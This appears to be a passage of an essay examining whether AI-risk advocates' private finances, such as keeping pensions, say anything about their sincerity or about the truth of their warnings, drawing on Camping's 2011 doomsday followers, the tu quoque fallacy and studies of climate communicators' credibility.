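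Even with a longer delay, the test would not work for a moderate risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, should ask for only about 11% more money after ten years than an equally patient person who sees no danger. Differences in patience change the amount people ask for by far more than that. Even over four weeks, Adventists wanted about $20 on average, nearly three times the median. A researcher who saw only Hubinger's choice could not tell whether he feared AI or preferred to have his money early.

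Camping's followers also believed that God had fixed the date and that they could do nothing to prevent the end, and most had spent a lot of time warning other people about it. Unlike these followers, an advocate who thinks governments can still stop the catastrophe has a reason to campaign for laws. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which particular features of people's doomsday beliefs predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore global threats, including AI. So asking how an advocate spends her working week is often a better test of her sincerity than asking whether she has a pension.

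### From disbelief to falsehood

On 21 May 2011 the sun set in New Zealand, where Camping had said the end would begin, and nothing happened. On the followers' online forum, the moderator suggested that the deadline might be midnight in Jerusalem, and people agreed in eight other posts within hours. After midnight passed there, somebody pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. The revisions went on until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual" judgment had taken place. His followers were wrong, even though they had passed a test of sincerity that few AI advocates could pass.

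A person's sincerity doesn't determine whether what they say is true. Suppose a doctor who smokes warns a patient that smoking is dangerous. If the patient concludes that smoking is safe because the doctor smokes, he commits the fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". He commits no fallacy if he concludes only that the doctor is a hypocrite or has failed to quit. Step 4 of the challenge is likewise a conclusion about the speaker. Step 5 commits the fallacy, unless the challenger adds a reason to think that the speaker's private view is well informed.

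Cowen offers such a reason when he suggests that advocates realize "deep down" that AI will not be so bad. A person's gut feeling sometimes deserves more weight than her argument. An experienced pilot's unease about an engine, for example, can be better evidence than her checklist. But pilots acquire that instinct from thousands of flights, and nobody has lived through an extinction. The research on fatal illness also counts against Cowen. Patients who carry on spending as before still die, so their spending does not show that they secretly know the diagnosis is wrong. Calm behaviour is normal whether or not a threat is real.

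An advocate's disbelief can still be some evidence against her warning if she knows the subject. Suppose a listener would give extinction a 10% chance if he knew that a particular expert meant her warning, and a 4% chance if he knew she didn't. He is 80% confident that she means it, so his estimate should be 8.8%. If he learns about her pension and his confidence in her falls to 77%, his estimate falls to 8.6%. If the pension is much stronger evidence that she doesn't mean it, and his confidence falls to 30%, his estimate falls to 5.8%. Even if she confessed that she had never believed the warning, his estimate would be 4%, because his other reasons for concern do not depend on her.

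The pension matters even less when the listener has heard from many experts. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had no audience to impress, and if one of them turned out to be a hypocrite, the listener would still have the others' answers. The challenge is strongest against a warning that rests on one person's word.

### When conduct is fair evidence

Many listeners, though, can't judge the technical case, so they have to decide whom to trust. For that purpose, an argument about the speaker is not a fallacy. This is the challenger's best defence. The logician Douglas Walton has argued that attacks on a person can also be useful because they draw attention to bias on either side of a debate.

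Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, measured how much weight people give to a climate advocate's conduct. They asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a distinguished climate scientist who tells the audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and recommends one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax. Somebody then asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version, he has a modest house, a low bill and efficient appliances. In the other, he has a large house and a high bill, and he hasn't switched to a green supplier. Each participant read one version, picked at random.

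The scientist's average credibility, on a scale from −1 to +1, was +0.51 with low energy use and +0.07 with high use. The same researchers had found almost the same gap in 2016, from +0.55 to 0.00. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that audiences in that earlier study objected less to a scientist's flights than to his energy use at home. Buying carbon offsets improved his reputation but did not fully restore it.

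Part of the drop comes from how the researchers measured credibility. One of their six statements was that the scientist's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and anybody who read about the large house would naturally disagree. If the average participant had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone, the score would have fallen by a third of a point, out of a total drop of 0.44. The other statements concern things like his sincerity and the quality of his advice. The six answers tended to move together, so participants were probably doing more than noting the contradiction.

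The participants were much less inclined to reject his proposals. On a five-point scale, support for five of the six policies was only about 0.2 points lower when he used a lot of energy. For the sixth, more renewable energy, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Most people seem to have lowered their opinion of the speaker a lot and of his policies only slightly, which is roughly the right response according to the arithmetic in the previous section.

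These figures probably overstate how much a pension hurts an AI advocate. The scientist in the story ignores his own advice, but very few AI advocates who pay into a pension are doing the same, because very few tell the public to stop saving. A closer parallel would be a campaigner who calls for a boycott of AI companies while paying one of them for a chatbot. The participants also encountered an imaginary scientist only once, on a screen, and they were younger and more liberal than the American public. Indiana University noted after the 2016 study that nobody yet knew whether the effect lasts.

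The research does offer advocates some encouragement. In a second experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a scientist who used to waste energy at home but had changed. He recovered most or all of his lost credibility, even in a version where he had only fitted efficient light bulbs and turned down his thermostat. They also cite a study of solar panel campaigners, which found that those who had panels installed on their own homes were far better at persuading others to install them. Solar panels are a costly signal that is also useful to the buyer, and people who warn of AI catastrophe have few equivalents.

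### The double bind

Some defenders say that advocates lose either way, because an advocate who lives normally looks insincere and one who doesn't looks unhinged. Suppose a government minister asks an advocate whether she is saving for retirement. If she says yes, he wonders why he should take her warning seriously. If she says she has cashed in her pension and spent the money on a farewell trip around the world and a bunker stocked with food, he doubts her judgment.

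On this account, most advocates live ordinary lives because conformity is easy and useful, whatever they believe about AI. People who expect a normal future can follow a standard plan: study, find a well-paid job, buy a house and insure their lives. There is no such plan for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and the possible catastrophes call for opposite preparations. If AI first makes the economy boom and then slowly takes control away from people, an advocate should save now and spend during the boom. If it starts a nuclear war, she may want farmland in New Zealand. She would have to work out her own plan, and strange choices could make colleagues and relatives trust her less. The damage could be greatest with funders and politicians, who treat a conventional life as a sign of good judgment.

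There is some evidence for the second half of the bind. Nate Soares stopped saving and had his views labelled a death cult, and the hunger strikers won over few sceptics. The climate studies can't settle the matter, because their virtuous scientist did only respectable things, such as owning an efficient boiler, that wouldn't make anyone seem unhinged. To test the bind properly, researchers would have to ask people whether they put more trust in an AI advocate who keeps her pension or in one who has spent it.

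However, a single consistent listener can't impose both halves. In the second row of the table, the listener expects an 83% chance of finding that the advocate has ordinary savings, which would lower his confidence to 77%, and a 17% chance of finding that she has stopped saving, which would raise it to 94%. Weighted by those chances, the two results must average to the 80% he started with. Likewise, if a pension lowers his overall trust in her, counting both her honesty and her judgment, the lack of a pension has to raise it. A challenger who dismisses the advocate in both cases had already made up his mind and is not using her savings as evidence. One advocate suspects that this is common. He doubts that challengers would change their opinion of the risk even if there were a perfect investment for betting on doom and advocates bought a lot of it.

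Advocates face a bind when they speak to two audiences. An economist may distrust them for saving money, while a government minister may distrust them for not saving, and both the economist and the minister can be consistent. An advocate who wants laws passed will reasonably care more about what the minister thinks.

But fear of looking odd excuses only what other people can see. The minister does not read the advocate's bank statements, and she could cut her pension payments without telling anyone. Camping's followers made their choices in private and still turned down the money. So conformity explains why an advocate wears a suit and does not live in a bunker, but it does not explain well the private finances of someone who claims to be almost certain of dying within ten years. She would need to appeal to habit or denial, which are believable explanations but not justifications.

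People who complain of the double bind concede much of this. They agree that someone convinced we will all die by 2030 shouldn't be saving for retirement or planning her children's careers. They accept that an advocate who expects a particular kind of catastrophe has sensible options. They also think Bloom's professor handled the question badly. Someone who announces a very high probability is more convincing if he has at least thought about what it means for his own life.

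They advise advocates to show, where it matters, that they are not planning for an economically normal future, but to avoid conspicuous eccentricity unless their friends and employers will tolerate it. They prefer that advocates bet on events that should come before a catastrophe rather than on the catastrophe itself, since someone who has been right about several such events has earned some trust about the next. They also think advocates should spend a lot of time trying to prevent the disaster, as many of the best-known ones already do.

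The advice about earlier events is the most useful to a listener who can't follow the technical argument. An advocate's pension is at best evidence of whether she believes what she says, while a record of her dated forecasts is also evidence of whether her beliefs tend to be true. Camping's followers could not have provided that second kind of evidence, no matter how much money they turned down.
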